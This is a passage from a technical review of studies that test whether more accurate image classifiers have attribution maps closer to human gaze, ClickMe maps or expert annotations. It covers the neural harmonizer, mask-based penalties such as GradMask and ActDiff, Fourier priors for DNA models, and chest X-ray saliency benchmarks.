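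Nearly all of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers using one collection of human maps. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) used human gaze instead of clicks and studied models that process both images and text. It tested two such models, Molmo and Qwen, alongside four models trained for the study. Molmo matched gaze about as well as the best of the four, while Qwen did much worse, so recent, general-purpose models can match gaze well or poorly.

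Molmo's maps also had the highest correlation of any model's with a simple measure of edges, at 0.46. Edges attract the eye, so some of Molmo's agreement with human gaze may not depend on understanding the scene. The four trained models still predicted gaze better than a map that always favours the centre, but by less than their raw scores suggest.

### The neural harmonizer

If accuracy itself lowered agreement, nobody could raise both at once. Fel and colleagues tested this with the neural harmonizer, a training method that rewards a network for classifying images correctly and for having gradient maps like people's. For each training image with a ClickMe map, it works as follows:

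1. Compute the network's input gradient g and take the human map h.
2. Make a series of smaller, blurrier copies of each map. The copy at level i is Pᵢ(g) or Pᵢ(h), and level 1 is the original.
3. Standardise every copy by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, written z below. The absolute size of the gradient then no longer matters.
4. Set all negative values to zero, so that only the areas of above-average importance count.
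5. Measure the distance between the two maps at each level and add up the distances.

The full loss is

loss = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺‖ + classification loss + λ₂ Σ θ²

where ⁺ stands for step 4, θ are the network's weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The last term discourages large weights. Images without a human map contribute only to the other two terms.

The blurred copies are there because people's clicks are imprecise. Suppose an image is a row of four pixels and the human map is (0, 0, 0, 4). One network's map is (0, 0, 4, 0), which is one pixel off, and another's is (4, 0, 0, 0), which is three pixels off. At full resolution, both have a distance of 2.45 from the human map. If the next copy averages neighbouring pairs of pixels, the human map and the first network's map both become (0, 2), while the second network's becomes (2, 0). The distances at this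 level are 0 and 1.41, so the first network gets a smaller total penalty.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. The vision transformer's agreement with the human importance maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, far above that of any of the original 84 models, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNet-B0's agreement also rose a lot, but its accuracy barely improved.

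Other changes to the training recipe might have caused the gains in accuracy. To check, Fel and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet-50 with the same recipe but without the human maps, and these versions only matched the published accuracy. Fel and colleagues do not describe the same check for the transformer.

High agreement is unsurprising when training rewards it and the test uses the same game and the same attribution method. With attention rollout, agreement did not improve (the correlation was 0.393 before harmonisation and 0.38 after). Fel and colleagues conclude that the harmonizer changes how the transformer combines visual information, not where it directs its attention. In the experiment with partly hidden animals, the harmonised networks, especially the transformer, also became more like people, although nothing in their training rewarded this. That result is evidence against the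 alternative explanation that training mainly reshaped the gradient.

Linsley and colleagues had found a similar double gain in 2018 by training a network's activity maps on ClickMe. Agreement rose from 63% to 88%, or from 46% to 82% after correction for chance, and classification accuracy also rose.

Highly accurate networks can therefore produce human-like maps. But in both cases the agreement came from training on human maps, so neither result suggests that greater accuracy alone would make a network's maps more human-like.

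### Seven networks on trees and birds

Jia and colleagues reported a strong correlation between accuracy and the quality of attribution maps, the opposite of what Fel and colleagues concluded. They trained seven networks on two tasks: detecting kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer, in 534 photographs, and identifying 200 species of bird. Experts had marked the pixels belonging to the trees, but for the birds, what served as the expert marking was only a box around the whole animal.

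They made attribution maps for each network with four methods: the input gradient, Guided Grad-CAM, GradientShap (which averages gradients between the input and a baseline) and one they call BackPropagation, apparently Guided Backprop. They scored the maps by AUC against the markings. The table shows the correlation between test accuracy and map quality across the networks. The rows without AlexNet are calculated from their figures.

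| Networks compared | Input gradient | Guided Grad-CAM | GradientShap | BackPropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, all seven | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Trees, without AlexNet | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Birds, all seven | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Birds, without AlexNet | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.52 | 0.15 |

For birds, the correlation depends almost entirely on AlexNet, the oldest network, which identified only 49.5% of the birds. Three of its four map scores were close to the chance level of 0.5. The other networks were 61% to 77% accurate, and among them accuracy is a poor guide to map quality. Inception-V3 was narrowly the most accurate, but ResNet-50's maps scored better with every method.

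The result for trees holds up better without AlexNet. But accuracy on trees ranged only from 92.6% to 98.1%, a difference of six test photographs out of 108. With seven networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.755 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation of 0.79 does. Many of the maps were also poor. Inception-V3, for example, was 95.4% accurate, but its maps had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53.

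In a second comparison, Jia and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and saved each network after each of 50 rounds of training. Accuracy and map quality were positively correlated over training for every network, method and dataset, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.97 for birds and from 0.36 to 0.80 for trees. The maps therefore tended to improve as a network learned its task, which fits the finding on synthetic DNA that large differences in accuracy are informative. These correlations are less useful for choosing between two fully trained networks, since any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

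Jia and colleagues then used the maps to decide which saved version, or checkpoint, of a network to keep. They gave each checkpoint a combined score on a small validation set:

score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × map quality

Only a fifth of the tree photographs were used for training and a tenth, about 53, for validation. For six of the seven networks, choosing checkpoints by map quality alone or by some mixture of map quality and validation accuracy gave higher test accuracy than choosing by validation accuracy alone. The largest gain was 0.9 percentage points, for AlexNet, and SqueezeNet gained nothing. These are the best results from 11 values of α, so they overstate the benefit a user could expect when choosing α in advance.

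Relying on map quality alone lowered Inception-V3's test accuracy from 82.2% to 76.9%. For AlexNet, expert markings on a tenth of the validation photographs, about five images, helped at least as much as markings on all of them. The method would therefore need little expert work, but the result also suggests that chance accounts for part of the gain.

### Three architectures and human gaze

Stefani and colleagues compared a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and Vision Mamba, a newer design that reads the patches of an image as a sequence and updates a running summary. They also trained a "frozen" version of the transformer, keeping nearly all its weights at their values from earlier training on ImageNet. The table gives test accuracy and two measures of agreement with gaze: the Pearson correlation (PCC) and the Jensen–Shannon similarity (JSS), which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps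 that do not overlap. The ResNet-50 agreement scores are for Grad-CAM.

| Images | Network | Accuracy | JSS | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Birds | ViT | 87.6% | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Birds | ViT, frozen | 83.7% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Birds | Vision Mamba | 84.3% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Faces | ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Faces | ViT | 97.9% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Faces | ViT, frozen | 70.2% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
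| Faces | Vision Mamba | 97.2% | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays | ViT, frozen | 73.8% | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Chest X-rays | Vision Mamba | 63.6% | 0.82 | −0.01 |

More accurate architectures did not consistently agree better with human gaze. The transformer was the most accurate on all three tasks, but ResNet-50 agreed better with gaze on birds and faces. On faces, Vision Mamba was more accurate than ResNet-50 but correlated negatively with gaze.

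On X-rays, whether the more accurate networks match human maps better depends on the similarity score. The four networks rank in reverse order of accuracy by JSS, but by PCC the two more accurate networks rank above the other two. Vision Mamba's high JSS, like its chi-square similarity, may come from thinly spread maps. The test set has only 107 X-rays, so the transformer's lead in accuracy over ResNet-50 is three images.

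The attribution method also made a large difference. Replacing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, a related method that needs no gradients, raised ResNet-50's JSS on X-rays from 0.55 to 0.74 and its PCC from 0.15 to 0.35. These changes are larger than the differences between ResNet-50 and the transformer, whose maps were made with different methods.

The two versions of the transformer are easier to compare, because they share an architecture and an attribution method. Training all the weights raised accuracy on every task, by 4 percentage points on birds, 7 on X-rays and 28 on faces. Agreement with the human maps also rose in five of the six comparisons. PCC rose on every task, while JSS rose on birds and faces but fell on X-rays, from 0.65 to 0.48. Stefani and colleagues conclude from that fall that freezing makes explanations of medical images more meaningful but lowers accuracy. However, the frozen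 network's PCC on X-rays was slightly negative, so its maps did not peak where the radiologist looked most.

### One architecture with eleven objectives

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* varied only the training objective. Classification is a discriminative task, in which a network learns the probability of each label y given an image x. A generative model learns how probable the image itself is. A joint energy-based model does both with the same outputs. If f_y(x) is the network's output for class y, then

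p(y | x) = exp f_y(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

p(x) = Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. The first formula is that of an ordinary classifier. Since nobody can calculate Z, training for the second raises the outputs for real images and lowers them for images that the model itself generates.

The objective is a mixture:

(1 − α) × log p(y | x) + α × c × log p(x)

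The factor c puts the two parts on the same scale. The network learns only to classify at α = 0 and only to model images at α = 1. The study trained 11 such networks on ImageNet, with α set from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and compared their maps with those in ClickMe.

Agreement was highest at α = 0.3 and lower at both ends of the range. The pure classifier's maps were fragmented. At α = 0.3, the maps concentrated on the parts people had marked, but they lost focus again with more generative training. The study suggests, post hoc, that people mark the features that best separate categories, which requires a strong discriminative component.

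To save computation, the study trained these networks on compressed codes from a separate, fixed network instead of pixels, and traced importance back to the pixels through that network's decoder. All 11 networks shared the decoder, so it is unlikely to explain the peak at 0.3, but it makes their scores hard to compare with those of the 84 networks.

The study does not analyse how ClickMe agreement relates to accuracy. Accuracy presumably falls as α rises from 0 (pure classification), and at α = 1 the part of the network that assigns labels is not trained. If so, raising α from 0 to 0.3 increased agreement but lowered accuracy, and raising it further lowered both.

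Agreement with the human maps also did not exactly track other human-like behaviour. The networks' mistakes on distorted and otherwise unfamiliar images were most like people's at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6. Their tendency to classify objects by shape instead of texture, which is strong in people, kept increasing with α well past the point where their maps best matched people's.

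## Training networks to attend to expert-marked regions

The neural harmonizer made networks more accurate and their attribution maps more human-like. If good maps and good generalisation both result from using the right features, a penalty that pushes a network's map towards an expert's marking should often raise its accuracy on new data too. Hospitals could then use radiologists' outlines to keep a network from relying on metal tokens or traces of the scanner.

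### What these experiments can show

Researchers cannot directly choose which features a network uses, so they usually add a term to the training loss that shrinks as the network's attribution map gets closer to the expert's marking. Training can reduce this term in two ways. For example, a network trained on lung images may start using the cloudy patch in the lung instead of traces in the image of the hospital it came from, and its predictions should then be more accurate at other hospitals. Or the network may keep using those traces while only its map changes.

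The second outcome is easy to produce on purpose. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays, iris scans and faces to produce class activation maps that highlight the edges of the image. This training need not harm performance. The values in each class's map determine the network's score for that class, and a two-class prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a network can add the same pattern to both maps without changing any prediction. Subtracting one class's map from the other's cancels such a pattern. In their examples, the result highlighted more plausible areas, such as the chest in an X-ray.

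If a penalty improves a network's attribution maps but not its accuracy, the claim that better generalisation produces better maps can still be true, because the penalty acts on the maps directly. An intervention that made a network generalise better without bringing its maps closer to the expert's markings would be stronger evidence against the claim.

### Penalties that use a mask

Viviano and colleagues compared several ways of training a network with a mask m, which is 1 at pixels inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere. The network needs the mask only during training.

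One of the penalties, GradMask, acts on the input gradient outside the mask. If y₀ and y₁ are the network's outputs for healthy and diseased, then

GradMask penalty = ‖(1 − m) × ∂|y₁ − y₀|/∂x‖

An older method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), uses the logarithms of the predicted probabilities instead:

RRR penalty = ‖(1 − m) × ∂(log p₀ + log p₁)/∂x‖²

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on y₁ − y₀, so the RRR penalty equals (1 − 2p₁)² times the square of the GradMask penalty. RRR therefore applies at full strength when the network is certain and weakens to zero as it becomes undecided (p₁ = 0.5).

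Their own method, ActDiff, does not involve attribution maps. It makes a second version of each image, x̃, by shuffling the pixels outside the mask, which destroys any pattern there but keeps the same range of brightness. It then compares the network's internal values oₗ for the two versions in each of n layers:

ActDiff penalty = (1/n) Σₗ ‖oₗ(x) − oₗ(x̃)‖

The penalty is zero if the network responds the same way to both versions of an image. ActDiff is meant to change what the network uses, and any improvement in the attribution map would result from that change. The simplest alternative, masked training, trains the network only on the shuffled images and then tests it on whole ones.

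### Crosses with a misleading box

Viviano and colleagues first used an artificial task in which the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In the training set, a small box always appeared at the bottom left of images with one cross and at the bottom right of images with two. They swapped these positions in the validation and test images, so a network that relied on the box would have an AUC of 1 in training and 0 on those images.

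An ordinary 18-layer network did that, and in the example Viviano and colleagues show, an ordinary network's attribution map fell entirely on the box. In an early version of the work, adding ActDiff raised the average validation AUC over ten runs from 0.00 to 1.00. Masked training reached 0.73, because the network was never shown a box in training and had not learned how to handle one. GradMask reached only 0.54. Viviano and colleagues suspected that the input gradient is never exactly zero, so the penalty adds constant noise.

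In the final experiments, networks with a higher AUC on this task tended to have attribution maps that overlapped more with the crosses. Accuracy and agreement can therefore rise together when the shortcut is separate from the crosses, the mask is exact and nothing else in the image predicts the label.

### Two X-ray tasks with a built-in shortcut

The same experiment is harder with real X-rays. Viviano and colleagues built a shortcut into the training data by choosing which images to include. In one task, the network had to recognise enlarged hearts in images from two public collections. The collection an image came from matched its diagnosis in 90% of the training images, and the test images had the opposite pattern.

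In the other task, the network had to recognise pneumonia in chest images. Of the training images with pneumonia, 90% were taken from one direction, such as front to back, while the validation and test images with pneumonia were taken mostly from the opposite direction. The dataset had 2,696 training images and 1,348 test images, and experts had drawn boxes around the pneumonia.

For each task, they also made a version without the shortcut. The table shows AUC on test images and the intersection over union (IoU) between the mask and the integrated-gradients map.

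| Task | Training | AUC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, shortcut | Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Enlarged heart, shortcut | ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Enlarged heart, shortcut | Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Enlarged heart, no shortcut | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Pneumonia, shortcut | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pneumonia, shortcut | ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Pneumonia, shortcut | GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 |
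| Pneumonia, no shortcut | Ordinary | 0.76 | 0.10 |

For the enlarged heart, ActDiff improved the maps far more than masked training did, but masked training produced the higher AUC. ActDiff's gain of 0.03 in AUC is also smaller than the ordinary network's standard deviation between runs, which was 0.05.

The pneumonia results challenge the expectation more directly. With ActDiff, a network that had usually been wrong became fairly often right, yet its maps overlapped even less with the experts' boxes. GradMask had the best maps of the three networks trained with the shortcut, but its predictions were no better than guessing. Across all their runs on X-rays with a shortcut, Viviano and colleagues found no relationship between better generalisation and better maps. They came to doubt that maps can be used to identify networks that have learned the wrong features.

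The rows without a shortcut fit the expectation better. In both tasks, the ordinary network trained without the shortcut had a higher AUC and a higher IoU than the one trained with it. Removing the shortcut from the data gives the network more reason to use signs of the disease, which could explain both increases. However, the networks had different test sets, so some of the difference in IoU may come from the images. For pneumonia, that difference is also small, at 0.05.

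### How much agreement the scores represent

In the heart task, the mask is a large circle rather than an outline of the heart. A network can match it by attending to the middle of the image, which is a much weaker result than locating what a cardiologist would point to.

Viviano and colleagues do not state the circle's size, but the scores put an upper limit on it if we assume that the highlighted region was as large as the circle. Suppose each covers a fraction *a* of the image. When *a* is above one half, the two regions overlap in at least 2*a* − 1 of the image, so their IoU is also at least 2*a* − 1. An average IoU of 0.33 therefore limits *a* to at most 0.665. By the chance formula for IoU, two regions of that size in unrelated positions would score at most about 0.50.

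ActDiff's score of 0.58 is above this limit, so its maps concentrated inside the circle. The ordinary networks' maps may not have done so. If the circle covers half the image, with a diameter of about 80% of the image's width, the chance level is 0.33, the same as the score of the ordinary network trained with the shortcut. If the circle covers 59% of the image, the chance level is 0.42, and even the ordinary network trained without the shortcut did no better than chance.

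The pneumonia boxes are smaller, and the scores are very low. If the boxes cover about a tenth of an image, the chance level is 0.05, the same as the ordinary network's score. Scores from 0.02 to 0.10 would then all come from maps that mostly miss the pneumonia.

The scores also depend on how the attribution map was made. An earlier version of the paper gives the same AUCs but different IoUs, apparently because it used the input gradient to make the maps. In that version, ActDiff raised the IoU for pneumonia from 0.13 to 0.15, and GradMask raised it to 0.22. For the enlarged heart, GradMask reached an IoU of 0.74. This high score is unsurprising because GradMask directly penalises the input gradient outside the mask.

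### Why the accuracy changed

The ActDiff penalty may not have caused the large gain for pneumonia. In their main experiment, Viviano and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 1.6. When they later searched a wider range of weights, the search selected a weight of about 10⁻¹², and the AUC rose slightly to 0.71. They suggest that the penalty is powerful even at tiny weights because the boxes are small, but a penalty multiplied by a trillionth should have almost no effect on training.

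The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, may explain more of this network's better generalisation than the mask does. It was 0.000017 in this run and about 0.01 for the ordinary network, nearly 600 times higher. Viviano and colleagues also kept the version of each network that did best on validation images with the shortcut reversed, so they could have saved a slowly trained network before it learned the shortcut. The network would still have generalised better without producing better maps, but the mask would have contributed little to the improvement.

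Choosing networks in this way requires validation images in which the shortcut no longer works. Viviano and colleagues repeated the experiment with validation images that had the same shortcut as the training images, and fixed the weight of each penalty at 1. Test AUC for detecting an enlarged heart was 0.64 for ordinary training, 0.69 for ActDiff, 0.74 for GradMask and 0.78 for masked training. For pneumonia, every method did worse than guessing, and ActDiff (0.33) did worse than ordinary training (0.37).

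The penalty can also hurt performance when there is no shortcut to suppress. In the main experiment, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged heart and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. The wider search brought the AUC for enlarged heart back to 0.93, but only by reducing the penalty's weight to almost zero.

An early experiment used GradMask to train an 18-layer network to detect the liver, the pancreas or the left atrium of the heart in scans. With only 128 training images and no added shortcut, GradMask raised the network's AUC from 0.86 to 0.89 for the liver, from 0.90 to 0.93 for the atrium and from 0.81 to 0.82 for the pancreas. These gains are in ordinary test accuracy, and they may arise because adding a penalty generally helps when data is scarce.

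### A penalty for DNA that needs no mask

Biologists can't outline every functional motif in the genome, but they know that motifs are usually at least six or seven letters long. *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models* (Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje) bases a penalty on this knowledge. The method treats the gradient map of a DNA sequence as a signal and splits it into frequencies. An isolated spike on one letter has strong high-frequency components, while a smooth hump over a whole motif consists mostly of low frequencies.

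If aᵢ is the share of the map's strength at frequency i, then

penalty = 1 − Σ wᵢaᵢ

where wᵢ is 1 up to a limit T, and 1 / (1 + (i − T)^0.2) above it. In a sequence of 1,000 letters, a wave that repeats every seven letters has a frequency of about 143, so T should be near that. A map with no strength above the limit has a penalty of 0. If half its strength is 32 steps above the limit, where the weight is 1/3, the penalty is 1 − (1/2 + 1/6), or 0.33. The penalty does not depend on where the motifs are or how many there are.

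They tested it on measurements of where proteins bind to DNA and of which DNA is accessible in K562 leukaemia cells. For each dataset, they trained 30 networks with the penalty and 30 without, starting from different random weights. The first two columns of figures show the best test accuracy. The last two show the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the importance scores identify the letters inside the measured regions.

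| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty | Map score, ordinary | Map score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 | 88.0% | 88.3% | 0.595 | 0.616 |
| GATA2 | 85.5% | 86.2% | 0.608 | 0.617 |
| Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 | 84.6% | 85.4% | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| K562 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.587 | 0.594 |

Accuracy and the map score both improved slightly in three of the four datasets. In the fourth, accuracy rose but the map score fell. Tseng and colleagues explain that the network also highlighted motifs of other proteins, which lie outside the measured regions but help predict binding. If so, the measured regions did not cover everything that matters for the prediction.

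The attribution maps improved much more where the marked regions were exact. On simulated sequences with planted SPI1 motifs, the share of importance inside the motifs rose from 0.218 to 0.659. The training penalty acted on the input gradient, but these scores come from DeepSHAP, which compares each sequence with shuffled copies of itself. The improvement therefore extended to attributions that training did not directly optimise, which makes it less likely that only the gradient changed.

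The penalty also made networks rely less on the proportion of G and C in the background. This proportion often differs between functional DNA and the rest of the genome, so a network can use it as a shortcut without recognising any motif.

On the SPI1 data, a penalty on large weights improved predictions more than the Fourier penalty did, but it lowered the map score to 0.585, compared with 0.595 for a network with no penalty. Choosing among these three networks by their predictions on held-out data would therefore have meant picking the one with the worst maps.

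Improving the map can also make predictions less accurate. Tseng and colleagues tested two other penalties on the map. One applies to every difference between neighbouring scores, and the other encourages a network to give importance to as few letters as possible. The map scores were 0.616 and 0.619, about the same as with the Fourier penalty, but the predictions were worse. When they reduced the weight of these penalties to improve the predictions, the map scores fell to 0.601 and 0.597. Both penalties discourage a network from using several real motifs, whereas the Fourier penalty allows any number of them.

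### Masks learned during training

Another way to avoid expert markings is to let a second network draw the masks. Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, do this with a method called ALIGN. The second network produces a mask M(x) for each image and learns to maximise

f_y(M × x) − f_y((1 − M) × x)

where f_y is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The difference is large if the classifier recognises the object from the masked part alone and fails on the rest. Further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier then learns to label the images and to make its Grad-CAM map match the mask, and the two networks take turns.

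ALIGN's mask depends on the features the classifier already uses. If a classifier recognises pneumonia from a metal token, the mask that best satisfies the formula covers the token, and the next step rewards the classifier for relying on it. ALIGN can make a network's attribution map more consistent with the evidence the network uses, but it has no step that identifies an expert's concept.

Hong and colleagues tested it on eight sets of photographs. Adding the map term raised accuracy on six sets and lowered it on two, with an average gain of 1.4 percentage points. They also tried fixed masks from the Segment Anything Model, a general program for outlining objects. They describe these masks as helpful, but accuracy was lower than without any map term on six of the eight sets, by 0.7 points on average. Outlines unrelated to the task can evidently mislead a classifier.

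In the out-of-distribution tests, models were trained on one of four photograph collections and tested on another. ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in eight of the twelve combinations and less accurate in the other four. Average accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 65.9%, and in one combination it fell from 73.4% to 65.8%. Four volunteers also compared ALIGN's masks with those of the Segment Anything Model, preferring ALIGN's in 149 cases and the other model's in 115. This comparison shows a modest advantage for ALIGN's masks, but it does not measure how well the classifier's own maps agree with people.

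Hong and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that better masks improve generalisation. If the labels have the same distribution in the training domain S and the test domain T, and all labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1, their bound is

|error in T − error in S| ≤ 4 × |average f in T − average f in S|

where error is the mean squared error. As printed, the bound is false. Suppose that every label is 0, and that a network always predicts 0 in S but predicts 1 and −1 equally often in T. The average prediction is 0 in both, so the right side is 0, but the error rises from 0 to 1.

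A corrected bound would pair each image in S with one in T that shows the same object on a different background, and average the size of the change in prediction. The squared error for a pair can change by at most four times the change in prediction, so this bound holds. A network whose predictions ignore the background will therefore not lose accuracy when only the background changes. This supports training networks to ignore irrelevant regions, but a network's predictions can ignore the background whatever its attribution map looks like.

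### Learning from human importance maps

Security researchers have similar reasons to use human maps, because systems that detect fake irises or computer-generated faces must cope with fakes of a kind they have never seen. The standard penalty in this field is the mean squared difference between a human importance map and the network's activation map for the correct class. Piland and colleagues compared it with three variants that also use the map for the wrong class:

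- The difference between the two classes' maps should match the human map.
- The correct class's map should match the human map, and the wrong class's map should match its inverse.
- The correct class's map should match the human map, and the wrong class's map should match the inverse of the correct class's map.

The table shows the average AUC over ten runs. For irises and faces, the test images contained kinds of fakes that were absent or rare in training.

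| Images | Standard penalty | Difference of maps | Inverse of human map | Inverse of correct map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.855 |
| Irises | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.790 |
| Faces | 0.602 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.609 |

The variants helped with faces, hardly helped with irises and slightly lowered accuracy on X-rays. All four methods use human maps, so the table shows the effect of changing the penalty, not of adding human guidance to ordinary training. AUC also does not measure whether the networks that predicted better had maps closer to the human ones.

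Crum and Czajka (2025), in *SAGE*, question whether guiding a network through its attribution maps is sound, because the maps may not reflect how it classifies. Their alternative, like ActDiff, works on the network's internal values. The network learns to respond to an image with everything outside the regions people marked blurred as it does to the original, and to an image with the marked regions blurred as it does to a fully blurred one. They report better classification than with several map-based methods.

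Gains in this field may come from general regularisation rather than from the content of the human maps. Noack and colleagues similarly found that scrambled targets improved robustness. Testing this explanation requires a control that trains networks on images paired with human maps made for different images.

### A shuffled control

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained one copy on maps of where people looked in each image and another, as a control, on maps shuffled between images. The maps covered 10,000 everyday scenes and approximated where people looked from their use of a mouse. The shuffled maps still favour the middle of the picture, as people do, but contain no information about the scene they are paired with.

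The training loss had two equally weighted terms. One was the KL divergence between the human map and the network's attention rollout map. The other penalised any change in the final internal summary of the image, from which the network predicts the class. Knights updated only the attention weights, about a third of the network's weights.

The transformer trained on the correct maps agreed more closely with people than both the original and the shuffled control on all five measures. Its correlation with the human map rose for all 5,000 validation images. Centre bias alone cannot explain its advantage over the shuffled control.

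The tuned transformer's maps were still far from human. Humans gave more attention to people and animals than to inanimate objects, by 0.077 on Knights's scale of attention density. The difference was 0.021 for the original transformer, 0.025 for the shuffled control, which was trained on maps from the wrong images, and 0.029 for the tuned transformer. Tuning therefore closed about 14% of the gap, and training on the wrong maps accounted for half of that. Humans also favoured small objects over large ones. The original transformer favoured large objects, and tuning reversed this preference.

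Tuning the network's attention did not change its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, corrupted ones or ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. For ObjectNet, the results were 89 times as likely if tuning had no effect on accuracy as if it had one, and the evidence was even stronger for the other two sets. This is partly because the loss penalised the network for changing the summary it classifies from. A network's attention can therefore become more human-like with no gain in accuracy on either test or out-of-distribution images.

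The same approach failed with a ResNet-50. The correlation between its Grad-CAM maps and the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights attributes this to the lack of separate attention weights in convolutional networks, which makes it hard to change which image regions they use without damaging what they have learned. But the neural harmonizer improved both accuracy and agreement in a ResNet-50, so the architecture cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike the harmonizer, Knights's method updated only the last block of layers, did not train the network to classify images, and used Grad-CAM maps instead of input gradients.

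## Tests of trained models against expert knowledge in medicine and molecular biology

Most medical and biological networks learn only from labels, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. These labels don't show where the disease or binding site is, so experts' knowledge of the locations provides an independent test of the networks' attribution maps. Researchers have run such tests on X-rays, DNA and drug molecules. Most of the tests assess one network's maps, and only a few compare networks that differ in how well they generalise.

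### Radiologists and Grad-CAM on the same X-rays

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten findings as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which showed how closely one expert can match another.

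All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The best combination was generally Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121, which outperformed Grad-CAM with two other architectures. Averaged over the ten findings, its intersection over union (IoU) was 24.0% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate.

Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its IoU was 128.1% higher. Such a large lead is possible partly because radiologists often outline the same finding differently. Their best average IoU, for enlarged hearts, was only 0.72. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding.

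The maps were worst for small, elongated and irregular findings, probably in part because the attribution method, Grad-CAM, used a grid of only 14 × 14 cells. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels wide. A network could therefore recognise a thin tube and still produce a map too coarse to trace it.

Grad-CAM handles some shapes badly, which makes it hard to tell whether better predictions bring better saliency maps. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the AUC was 0.969, one of the highest of the ten findings, but the hit rate was only 35.5%, compared with above 90% for the radiologists. A high AUC for a finding therefore does not guarantee a good map, though the low hit rate may partly reflect the devices' shapes. Comparing a more accurate and a less accurate network on the same finding would be a fairer test.

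Saporta and colleagues averaged the predictions and maps of several saved versions of each network. For DenseNet-121, the averaged maps had a higher IoU than the best single version's maps for all ten findings, and a higher hit rate for six. Averaging usually improves predictions, but it also removes random noise from maps, so the better maps may not result from better predictions.

Confident predictions tended to have better maps. The network's predicted probability was positively correlated with IoU for every finding, and the rank correlation over all findings was 0.285. Some of this correlation comes from the scoring method, because Saporta and colleagues replaced the map with a blank one when the probability was below a threshold, so a finding that the network missed scored zero. They also analysed the hit rate, using only images where the finding was present, and it was positively correlated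 with confidence for four of the ten findings.

### More accurate medical networks

Some newer comparisons support the usual expectation that models that generalise better also match expert knowledge better. *Is our attention misplaced?* (2026) tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on chest X-rays and mammograms. The transformer was more accurate (77.4% against 70.4% on X-rays, and 95.5% against 90.3% on mammograms), and its maps agreed better with radiologists' annotations (94.7% against 88.1% on X-rays, and 97.0% against 94.9% on mammograms). These agreement scores are far above those in the Stanford benchmark, so the measure must be more lenient. If it counted matching pixels, a blank map would score 95% for a lesion that covers 5% of the image.

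*XBench* (2025) examined models that process both images and text, and found a strong correlation between their ability to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and their ability to locate them. Models pretrained on chest X-rays also agreed better with radiologists than general-purpose models did. Training on chest X-rays could improve both abilities, so the correlation may mainly reflect the difference between specialist and general-purpose models.

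Networks with similar accuracy can have very different saliency maps. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer had AUCs of 0.847 and 0.837 on X-rays from the NIH, the source of their training data. On the Stanford benchmark, their Grad-CAM hit rates were 57.5% and 38.1%. Grad-CAM suits transformers poorly, so this difference may come from the method rather than from what the networks learned.

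The same study tested both networks at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, which provides rare data on out-of-distribution accuracy. The table shows how the networks' average AUC (over the findings labelled at both places) and hit rate (over all annotated findings) differed from the NIH values.

| Network and test hospital | Change in AUC | Change in hit rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
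| DenseNet-121, Stanford | −0.033 | +5.4 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | +0.064 | −16.0 |
| Transformer, Stanford | −0.041 | +18.0 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | +0.069 | +3.6 |

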